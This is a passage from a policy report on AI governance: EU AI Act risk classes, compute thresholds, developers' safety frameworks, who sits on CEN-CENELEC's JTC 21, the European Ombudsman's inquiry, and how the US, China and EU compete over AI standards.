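The software scan would cover 100 million of these documents, including about 1,000 of the dangerous ones. Its keywords and classifiers would determine whether it flagged them. Even if it flagged them all, the sample could still pass, because the 98% threshold allows 2 million unacceptable documents in a sample of that size. The standards also require developers to filter all their data before training, so the sample test is not the only safeguard. But a developer that wants to exclude a few very dangerous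 documents needs a targeted search, and it can learn little about whether that search worked from a low average rate of unacceptable documents.

The check on source details is stricter because a single missing entry means failure. If 0.3% of items lack a required entry, a sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one such item. However, the listed checks cover only whether the entries are present, so an item with a false web address could pass unless the assessor also looked up the page.

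### Trade secrets and disclosure

Developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep their data sources private. A model's quality depends partly on how well its developer chooses and combines data, and a competitor could copy a detailed list of sources. Copyright holders could use the same list to identify whom to sue. Blankvoort and colleagues attribute the industry's growing secrecy to both reasons. The commercial reason is a stronger argument for confidentiality, because the legal claims developers want to avoid may be justified.

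Rights holders, on the other hand, cannot enforce their rights if they do not know who used their work. Privacy authorities and researchers face a similar problem. The Commission tried to balance these interests by requiring more detail about public sources than private ones. It argues that licensed data need little disclosure because the rights holders are parties to the contracts. This argument is less convincing when a publisher or collecting society signs for thousands of authors, some of whom may not know about the deal.

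| Rule or format | Who can see the information | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| EU template | Anyone | Rights holders with large websites; developers that use licensed data or many small sites |
| Draft EN 18284 | Mainly the company and its assessors | Developers that want to keep details from the public |
| OASIS metadata | Whoever receives it with the data | Companies that buy data |
| Croissant | Usually anyone who can see the dataset | Users of datasets that are already public |
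| IETF signals | Anyone | Website owners, if developers respect the signals |
| China's 2025 standards | The company, its assessors and the authorities | The state, which can get detail that the public cannot |

Developers could protect most of their secrets and still answer individual rights holders. They would keep a detailed record, as the Chinese standards require, and let verified owners ask about their own work. The owner of a cooking forum, for example, would learn whether and when a developer had copied it, but nothing about the developer's other sources. Without verification, a competitor could reconstruct the full list of sources by sending thousands of requests.

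The EU and China have both recommended, but not required, that companies answer questions about their data. The European Commission's recommendation covers questions about unlisted domains. In China, TC260's 2024 document recommended that companies answer outsiders' questions about their use of data and publish a summary of the parts involving intellectual property. The intellectual property rules in the two 2025 standards contain neither recommendation.

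## Who draws the lines between AI risk classes?

An AI system's risk class often determines how much a company must record about its data and whether it needs an outside assessor. Setting up risk classes means deciding which classes should exist, what test puts a system in each one, and what duties follow. Legislatures have mostly kept the first decision for themselves. The EU's AI Act created classes for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, while California and New York created a class for large frontier developers.

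Legislatures share control of the tests that determine an AI system's risk class. The European Commission fills in much of the detail through guidelines, and companies usually classify their own products before any authority looks at them. Standards bodies have little say over which class a system belongs to, but more over what the company must do as a result.

### Two ways to be high-risk in the EU

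Article 6 of the AI Act sets a product test and a use test for classifying AI systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both with examples. A system meets the product test if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. It meets the use test if its provider, the company that develops it or has it developed, intends it for a use listed in Annex III.

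In July 2026 the European Union narrowed the product test through the Digital Omnibus. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would be dangerous. The test also excludes products that need a third-party assessment only because of, for example, radio interference that poses no danger to health.

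Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes software that helps a gas appliance burn fuel efficiently. The Commission's draft treats this software as a safety component, even if its maker sees it as a way to save money, because a fault could release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion. Most smart-home appliances are not high-risk, because a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. The draft predates the Omnibus, but the amended definition appears to give the same results.

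The draft also keeps a product in the high-risk class when its manufacturer uses harmonised standards to avoid an outside assessment. Some companies had hoped that such products would leave the class, but the Commission rejected that reading. Had it accepted, a standards committee could have moved whole groups of products out of the class by finishing a standard.

The European Parliament and the Council wrote the list of uses in Annex III, which names specific uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The Commission can add or remove uses under conditions set in the Act, but Parliament or the Council can block the change.

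Whether an AI system has a listed use depends partly on how its provider describes it. The European Commission looks at manuals, advertising, contracts and technical documents. If the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows customers using the product to choose employees.

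Technical vocabulary matters most in biometrics. Border-gate software that compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph only verifies who she is, and the Act does not treat it as high-risk biometric identification. If the gate also compares her face with a criminal database, it is identifying her, and the system is high-risk. The European Commission cites both the Act and an ISO/IEC vocabulary standard to explain these terms. A standards body's language therefore has a small but direct place in a classification test, although legislators had already put the important definitions in the Act.

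### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
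- It prepares material for a later assessment, for example by indexing files.

A provider does not have to show separately that its system poses little risk. But the Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly, because the exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence decisions. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability, health or work performance.

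Small design choices can change a system's risk class. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt. If it also labels some documents "useful" and others "less useful", it loses the exemption, because those labels are judgements that may influence the officer. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself restore the exemption, which depends on what the software is for.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the reasons, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Omnibus kept registration but reduced the information providers have to enter, so outsiders will have less information for identifying doubtful exemptions.

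The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. They were still a draft on 12 November 2026, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) described their likely effect on employers. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, and says national authorities are likely to follow the Commission's approach. If they do, they will use the Commission's examples to decide most ordinary cases long before a court hears one.

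### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Once a system is high-risk, its provider must reduce the risks until those that remain are acceptable. The AI Act does not define an acceptable level of risk. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, EN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

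In an invented example, 700 qualified men and 300 qualified women apply for jobs through recruitment software. The software wrongly rejects 42 of the men (6%) and 33 of the women (11%), or 7.5% of all the qualified applicants.

| Provider's criterion | Result | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| The software wrongly rejects no more than 10% of qualified applicants | 7.5% | Yes |
| The rates for men and women differ by no more than 3 percentage points | 5 points | No |

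Both criteria are objective, so a provider could choose either unless other parts of the standard rule one out. EU discrimination law might still prohibit software that passes. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by the Greek standards body ELOT, explains that the draft requires providers to consider fundamental rights as well as health and safety. So a provider could not ignore discrimination, but it would have considerable freedom in how to measure it.

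The sentence about acceptable levels closely follows one in ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. Setting no single level makes sense in that standard, because it covers products as different as hearing aids and heart valves. But an outside assessor often checks a medical device maker's criteria before the device goes on sale. Most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, so an authority's investigation may be the first time anyone else sees their criteria.

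The draft standard went to CEN's members in May 2026, and the public enquiry in Germany ran until 11 November. JTC 21 could still make the standard stricter, for example by requiring providers to measure errors separately for each affected group. This would limit providers' choices without setting a numerical threshold.

### Computing power as a test

Legislators wanted a test for general-purpose models that developers could apply before knowing everything a model can do, so they chose the number of computing operations used to train it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

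Engineers often estimate the total computation needed to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens it learns from, then by six. The examples below are invented.

| Training | Operations | EU limit (10<sup>25</sup>) | California limit (10<sup>26</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Below | Below |
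| The same model, plus 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to generate some of its training data | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Above | Below |
| 500 billion parameters, 32 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Above | Below |
| The same model, plus 10<sup>25</sup> operations of later training by trial and error | 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Above | Above |

The rules for counting can therefore decide the class of a model near the limit. Two such rules came from outside the standards bodies. Commission guidelines from 2025 include the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. California's law explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) but does not mention generated data.

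The threshold has a different legal role in the EU and California. In the EU, a model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the class because of its abilities or its number of users, and can change the threshold, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council. In California, a state department will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

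California and New York, like Illinois, reserve their main duties for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature first passed a version of its law that instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on training but sold nothing would have been a large developer under that version but would not be one under the final law, although its model would be just as capable.

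Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one and obtain many of the same abilities with far fewer operations. The Commission's power to add smaller models to the class deals with this better than a fixed threshold, but gives companies less certainty.

### The levels that developers set for themselves

Frontier developers also define their own risk classes. Their safety frameworks typically name a kind of harm, describe an ability that would make the harm more likely, and list the safeguards the developer must have ready before releasing a model with that ability.

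OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for example by helping people with only basic training make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it could open new routes to severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels" for several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 used "AI Safety Levels", named after the safety levels of biological laboratories.

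Turning such descriptions into a test requires more choices. Suppose novices complete 20% of the steps of a difficult laboratory procedure with an internet search, and 50% with a model's help. That is 2.5 times as many steps, or a gain of 30 percentage points. The model would stay in the lower class if its developer looks for a threefold improvement, but would go in the higher class if the developer looks for a gain of 25 percentage points.

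Developers also decide what to do when test results are unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its third level. It had not established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer rule out that it did. A developer that waited for clear evidence would have kept the same model in the lower class.

A company can also remove a class. OpenAI's 2025 framework stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. But OpenAI also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The code limits developers' choice of which harms to cover but lets them set most of the risk levels. For each risk, they normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A developer's framework must also show who in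 the company is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking these risks, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

State laws give these private levels legal force. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities, and to follow it. As in Illinois, the developer chooses the thresholds, and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million if the developer breaks its own rules.

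The European Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Until it does, developers have more control than any standards committee over the classes for dangerous abilities.

### One hiring tool under each regime

Suppose a software firm sells a hiring tool built on another company's general-purpose model. The model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and its developer earns $2 billion a year. In the EU, the tool's class depends on what it does. AI Act Service Desk's *Employment*, a page of examples from the Commission, covers several versions:

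| What the tool does | EU class |
|---|---|
| Helps an applicant improve her own CV | Not a listed use |
| Copies details from CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Listed use, but exempt |
| Checks a lawyer's registration with the bar association | Listed use, but exempt |
| Ranks applicants or labels them "high fit" and "low fit" | High-risk |
| Searches applicants' backgrounds and gives each a risk score | High-risk |

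The tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because they rely on its scores when choosing whom to interview.

An exempt database and a high-risk ranking tool can be almost the same software, with a difference that a programmer might see as one setting. When a recruiter searches for nurses with five years of experience, the software could list every match alphabetically or rank them by estimated suitability. The alphabetical list is probably exempt, but ranking by suitability evaluates people, so it probably makes the tool high-risk.

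The other regimes mostly classify the underlying model or its developer:

| Regime | What it classifies | Result | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on high-risk systems | The hiring tool | High-risk if it ranks applicants | The meaning of "narrow procedural task" or "profiling" |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The model | Systemic risk, unless its developer can show otherwise | The rules for counting operations |
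| California and New York | The model's developer | Large frontier developer | The counting rules or the developer's revenue |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | The service | Covered if the public can use it | The meaning of "public" |
| Developers' own frameworks | The model's dangerous abilities | Depends on its test results, not on its use in hiring | The developer's choice of harms and tests |

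In China, a job site that offered the tool to all its visitors would fall under the rules on generative AI and face the safety tests described earlier. Those rules would not cover a company that used the tool only inside its own recruitment department, though other Chinese laws would still apply.

A hiring product can therefore be high-risk in Europe even though its developer's framework doesn't cover hiring. The EU rules address the risk that a person unfairly loses a chance at a job, while developers' frameworks mainly address rare events that could hurt many people. A model that its developer rates below "High" may still treat job applicants unfairly.

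### Do fixed classes work for agents?

An agent can take on tasks that nobody anticipated when it went on sale. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents undermine the AI Act's underlying assumptions that a system has clear boundaries, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. The paper also points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

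Suppose an AI office assistant is sold for writing emails and managing calendars. A manager asks it to arrange job interviews, which is an exempt task. If she later asks it to choose the best 10 of 200 applicants, the same software is doing high-risk work because of a one-sentence instruction.

*Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that, under the Act, an employer that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can become its provider. The employer must then meet all of a provider's duties. The original developer normally has to help with documents and technical access, but under the Omnibus it is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

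This answer will probably work less well in practice than on paper. The manager may not know that her request has legal consequences, and her company is unlikely to have the technical documents that a provider needs. Every developer of a general assistant has a reason to exclude high-risk uses, because doing so keeps the product out of the high-risk class and removes the duty to help. Clear exclusions would be more convincing if the developer also built the assistant to refuse such requests.

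In its draft, the Commission also tries to stop companies from splitting a high-risk task into harmless-looking parts. If one agent reads CVs, another scores them and a third arranges interviews, the Commission would treat them as one high-risk system. This approach works well when a single company designed the whole arrangement, but it is harder to apply if an employer's agent finds and uses another firm's scoring agent on its own, because no company may have intended the combination.

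Defenders of the Act can also point to its rules for general-purpose models, which apply however a customer uses an agent. These rules could reduce the risk that an agent helps with a cyberattack, but they do much less for the 190 applicants whom the office assistant rejected.

Even a correct risk classification may lead to duties that suit AI agents badly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. It found suitable products and responded to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. A later version lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices. The losses came from a long series of decisions, many of them reasonable on their own, so a test that scored each answer for accuracy could have missed the problem.

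A shop like this would not normally be high-risk under Annex III, and the small losses do not suggest that it should be. The experiment is better evidence about how to test agents than about which class they belong in. For agents that do high-risk work, JTC 21 could write tests that cover a whole task, such as filling a vacancy from the first application to the final choice.

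## Who writes Europe's AI standards, and does their background matter?

Many of JTC 21's experts work for companies that will have to meet the committee's standards. Nobody outside the committee knows exactly how many, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts. Under their code of conduct, participants who pass on information from a meeting must not reveal anyone else's identity or employer without consent. The committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Two attempts to count the experts by background reached opposite conclusions about which group is the majority.

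### Two counts, two majorities

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) identified 143 people as working on JTC 21. Most were found through a LinkedIn search for people who said they worked on it, and a few others appeared in colleagues' posts or conference profiles.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
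| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. The Commission did not dispute this at the time. It told the researchers that industry still made up most of the participants, though it thought civil society clearly had more experts than in other areas of safety regulation.

In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness surveyed the committee's experts on their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The European Commission later cited the results as showing that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee.

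JTC 21's membership is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months. The difference may come partly from how consultants were counted. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies, because companies are often their clients. The Commission did not say how they were classified in the questionnaire, and a self-employed consultant could reasonably have described herself as independent. If all 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample had been counted as independent, the corporate share of the 143 people would have fallen to 38%. That is an extreme case, since some of the 24 worked for large firms such as Deloitte and Ernst & Young.

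The results also depend on who answered the questionnaire. Suppose JTC 21 has 300 experts, 165 of them (55%) from industry. If 40% of the industry experts and 60% of the others reply, the replies come from 66 industry experts and 81 others, so industry appears to be in the minority. The Commission did not say how many experts replied.

The LinkedIn sample covered 143 people, while the Commission put the total at more than 200, and the researchers could not confirm every person's membership. The sample may also overstate the share of consultants. The researchers saw no reason to think that some groups advertise their membership more than others, but a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason to mention JTC 21 online than a civil servant does.

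The count only partly supports the claim that American technology giants dominate the committee. More than half of the 54 company representatives came from European firms. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, came from American firms, roughly as many as came from civil society. But the American firms were few, and their representatives included four from Microsoft, four from IBM and two from Amazon. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

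Participants in meetings see only each speaker's name and country, so several experts from one company can also make agreement look broader than it is. One anonymous participant recalled seeing people from seven countries make very similar points and later realising they all had the same manager.

### Who sits behind the national votes

National bodies, not the experts, vote on JTC 21's standards. A few publish the membership of the AI committees that decide their position. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts the share of members who represent corporate interests at 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members.

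The same research found that Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21. In February 2024, Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted a meeting of all the delegations at the company's Dublin office. Amazon sponsored the delegations' meeting in Turin that November.

The head of a delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed, so a Microsoft employee leading Germany's delegation cannot simply vote in Microsoft's interest. The head still has some influence over how others hear that position. One JTC 21 expert said a delegate can support a proposal without enthusiasm, or abstain in a way that prompts others to object.

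Membership figures probably understate the advantage of large companies, because many members do little. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A group with 9% of the members could be very influential if it supplied two of those five writers, or have almost no influence if its members could attend only occasionally.

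### What it costs to take part

A company usually joins through a national standards body, which charges a membership fee. A multinational can easily pay this fee in every country where it has an office. People involved in the work told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies also pay consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

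For small organisations, time is probably a bigger obstacle than fees. One non-profit's expert waited nine months for access to the documents. A representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that attending the meetings and combining her members' comments was a full-time job.

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that companies might neglect. The Commission's yearly averages cover all their standards work, not only AI:

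| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
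| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins several working groups |

The four organisations together receive about €4.2 million a year. If one expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four people to cover every subject from machinery to AI. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of the four organisations' costs, but it also notes in its evaluation that they still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. The grants may therefore cover their current work but not the work they would need to do to match a large company.

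None of the four has a vote, but their leadership posts are substantial, particularly SBS's post in the working group that wrote EN 18286. Other civil society groups also take part, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights and the equality network Equinet.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

Public accounts of participants changing a draft are rare, partly because drafts and minutes are confidential. The best-documented case is the early work on quality management, which led to EN 18286.

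According to an expert who worked on both SC 42 and JTC 21, large American companies pressed the committee to adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. They also had an advantage in the drafting, because the Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 for SC 42 was JTC 21's editor for quality management. Other experts objected that 42001 covered an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act covered products. The two sides eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what suited the Act and replace the rest. The argument delayed the work by more than a year.

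SC 42's definition of risk caused a related dispute, because a company could have used it to weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits. The same expert said nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21.

ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) records that the working group agreed unanimously on a draft in October 2025. Large companies did not get the text they first wanted, but they accepted the one that replaced it.

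Opponents of a corporate proposal won in this case, but it is unclear whether civil society made the difference. The European Commission also judged 42001 unsuitable and could have refused to cite a standard that copied it. Much of the account comes from one anonymous expert, though the Commission and Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, confirmed the objections to 42001. Some people involved suspected that large companies wanted the delay because it kept the work at international level for longer, but they offered no direct evidence. Civil society experts said they had improved protections for fundamental rights in other drafts, but did not identify a clause they had changed.

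International drafts can shape European ones without any such dispute. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Of seven such texts with a named editor, six had an editor from a company. Anyone who objects has to argue for each change to an existing text, while the editor's company may already comply with that text.

### The fast track of October 2025

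By autumn 2025 the standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC's Technical Boards, which oversee both bodies' programmes, changed the procedure. On 30 September they postponed any new JTC 21 project that the Commission had not requested. Between 14 and 16 October they adopted two further measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes as exceptional and temporary:

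- Small drafting groups of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments.
- If a draft passed the vote at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual final vote.

Leaders of several AI standards projects objected within days. They argued in a letter that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the standards bodies' internal rules and the basic principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). Committee members also warned of "serious unintended consequences", according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

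CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the four EU-funded organisations and that every draft would still go to its working group and to a public enquiry. ETUC reports that JTC 21's chair then took account of the experts' concerns when preparing a plan to carry out the measures.

Skipping the final vote could allow a standard to be published with known flaws. Suppose a disability organisation notices during the public enquiry that a draft's tests for recruitment software leave out disabled applicants. Normally, the committee can correct the tests before the final vote. On the fast route, if the draft has passed, CEN and CENELEC would publish it unchanged and deal with the comment in the next version. Companies could meanwhile rely on the uncorrected tests, unless the Commission noticed the problem and refused to cite the standard.

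The drafting groups could also favour large companies, since "already active" experts tend to be those whose employers pay for their time. The effect may be modest, because if five people were already writing most of the text, a small drafting group partly makes that arrangement official. A small group could even help a civil society expert who gets a place, since she would have fewer meetings to attend.

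EN 18286, the first standard to gain legal effect, had a final vote in June 2026 rather than using the shortcut. The measures also did not end the delays. CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, but the draft on risk management was still open for comment in Germany in November.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In its July 2025 complaint to the European Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory asked for working papers and experts' affiliations to be published, for consultants to name their clients, and for a better balance of interests on the committee. It proposed the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on new laws and policies, as a model.

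The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions for the Commission. She was particularly concerned about the Commission's earlier statement that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The statement seemed hard to reconcile with the court rulings that require the Commission to monitor those bodies' work in detail.

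The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete. It accepted its duty to monitor the process but maintained that CEN and CENELEC, as private organisations, were responsible for their own procedures. It defended industry's strong role, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the standards' main users.

The Commission also rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If the same rule applied to JTC 21, it would exclude anyone whose employer sells AI systems, including many of the people who know how the systems work.

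This is a good reason not to copy the rule on conflicts of interest, but it is not a reason to keep affiliations private, since publishing them would exclude nobody. The French, British and Dutch lists show that a standards body can publish them. In telecommunications, researchers could study who became a committee chair because they had hundreds of thousands of attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF. Nobody outside JTC 21 can do a similar study of the AI standards.

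The Commission has a stronger case against publishing minutes and working papers. It says publishing them would harm the bodies' commercial interests. Experts may also speak less openly if their competitors can read what they said. The bodies could partly address this concern by publishing the reasons for each major choice without saying who said what.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission again. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored JTC 21 and tried to include more groups. She was not yet satisfied about transparency, because the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public could see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal powers to demand more openness.

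In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration because, in her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

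The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN and CENELEC. She did not decide which count of JTC 21's members was right or whether companies had too much influence. Greater transparency is also among the aims of the Standardisation Regulation that the Commission proposed in October, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026).

### Should private bodies settle questions of rights?

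Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with health and safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. According to researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the AI Act is the first law to use them to show compliance with fundamental rights. Critics argue that a committee of engineers can measure how often software rejects women, but has no special authority to decide how large a gap in rejection rates between women and men is acceptable. Legislators or judges normally settle such questions.

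Critics also doubt that procedures protect rights well. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standards work for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, pointed out that a company could complete every step a standard requires for detecting bias and still sell a system that harms people.

Defenders reply that the law cannot contain every technical detail. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, one of the critics, accepts that a law with that much detail would be even more complex, but she does not think private organisations should decide questions of fundamental rights. The Commission also argues that standards bodies supply expertise under public control, through the public enquiry and its own review of the standards.

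Public control works best when a draft conflicts with the Act, as the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 showed. It is weaker when several technical choices would satisfy the Act, because the Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content in such cases. Suppose one draft allows recruitment software to wrongly reject women 3 percentage points more often than men, another allows 5 points, and both are lawful. The Commission might have to accept whichever draft the committee chose, although the choice affects thousands of applicants.

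So far JTC 21 has tended to avoid such choices. Its draft on risk management sets no acceptable level of risk and leaves companies to choose their own criteria. This limits the committee's power over questions of rights, but it gives much of that power to the companies that sell the systems rather than to elected representatives.

Parliament and the Council could set the most important limits themselves and leave JTC 21 to decide how to measure them. For example, legislators could make the political choice of how far women's and men's rejection rates may differ, and statisticians could work out how many applications are needed to measure that difference reliably. But legislators would have to agree on a figure for each use, and they rely on standards partly to avoid that work.

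## How do the United States, China and the European Union compete over AI standards?

The argument in JTC 21 over ISO/IEC 42001 was partly about whether Europe's rules should come from a European committee or an international one. The answer matters to other governments because their companies can sell abroad more easily when foreign standards match their existing practices. The United States, China and the European Union all have strategies for international standards, but each relies on a different source of influence.

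| | Who leads the work | Main source of influence | Aim abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Companies, with help from NIST | Widely used American products, and early drafts | Standards that suit American products, and less foreign regulation |
| China | State agencies, which organise companies | A large home market, and many proposals | A bigger role in ISO, IEC and ITU |
| European Union | CEN and CENELEC, often at the Commission's request | Access to the EU market | International standards that fit EU law |

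### The United States writes the first draft

The US government is officially one participant among many in setting standards. NIST's slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), describe the American approach as industry-led, market-driven and voluntary. ANSI, a private organisation, holds the American vote at ISO.

NIST's best-known contribution is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which divides managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that sells recruitment software might put someone in charge of the software's risks (govern), list the people it could harm (map), test how often it wrongly rejects them (measure) and decide whether to fix or withdraw it (manage). The framework has no pass mark, and companies can use as much of it as they like.

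NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has spread mainly because others reuse it. Some standards cite it, and tables called "crosswalks" match its parts to those of other frameworks and standards. A company that already follows NIST's framework can use a crosswalk to see how much of a foreign standard it meets, so it has less reason to start again with another system.

NIST is now trying to enter the standards process earlier with "zero drafts". It picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full text and proposes it to a standards body. The first draft, on public documentation of datasets and models, was open for comment until 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST is preparing another on testing.

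NIST says its zero drafts are meant to speed up standards work and widen participation. Both reasons are plausible, since people can comment without joining a committee. But a zero draft also gives NIST the advantage of writing the starting text, as editors from large companies did in JTC 21. NIST's documentation draft lists fields that developers "should or could" include. If a committee kept that wording, an auditor could not fail a company for leaving a field empty. A European expert who wanted "shall", which would make the fields mandatory, would have to persuade the committee to change each one.

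The White House has been more openly competitive than NIST's engineers. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards. It also recommends using the US position in international bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", as quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan criticizes some of these bodies for pushing burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a law firm analysis, says the plan still calls for American participation because China might otherwise fill the gap.

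A month earlier, the U.S. Department of Commerce had turned the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One of its tasks was to help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". This is hard to do through SC 42, where the United States has one of about 48 votes. It is more realistic for de facto standards, which spread when customers choose American products.

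### What changed in Washington in 2026

In February 2026, CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents. It covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Protocols that let agents work with other firms' software are compatibility standards, so a popular American design could spread without any law or treaty requiring it.

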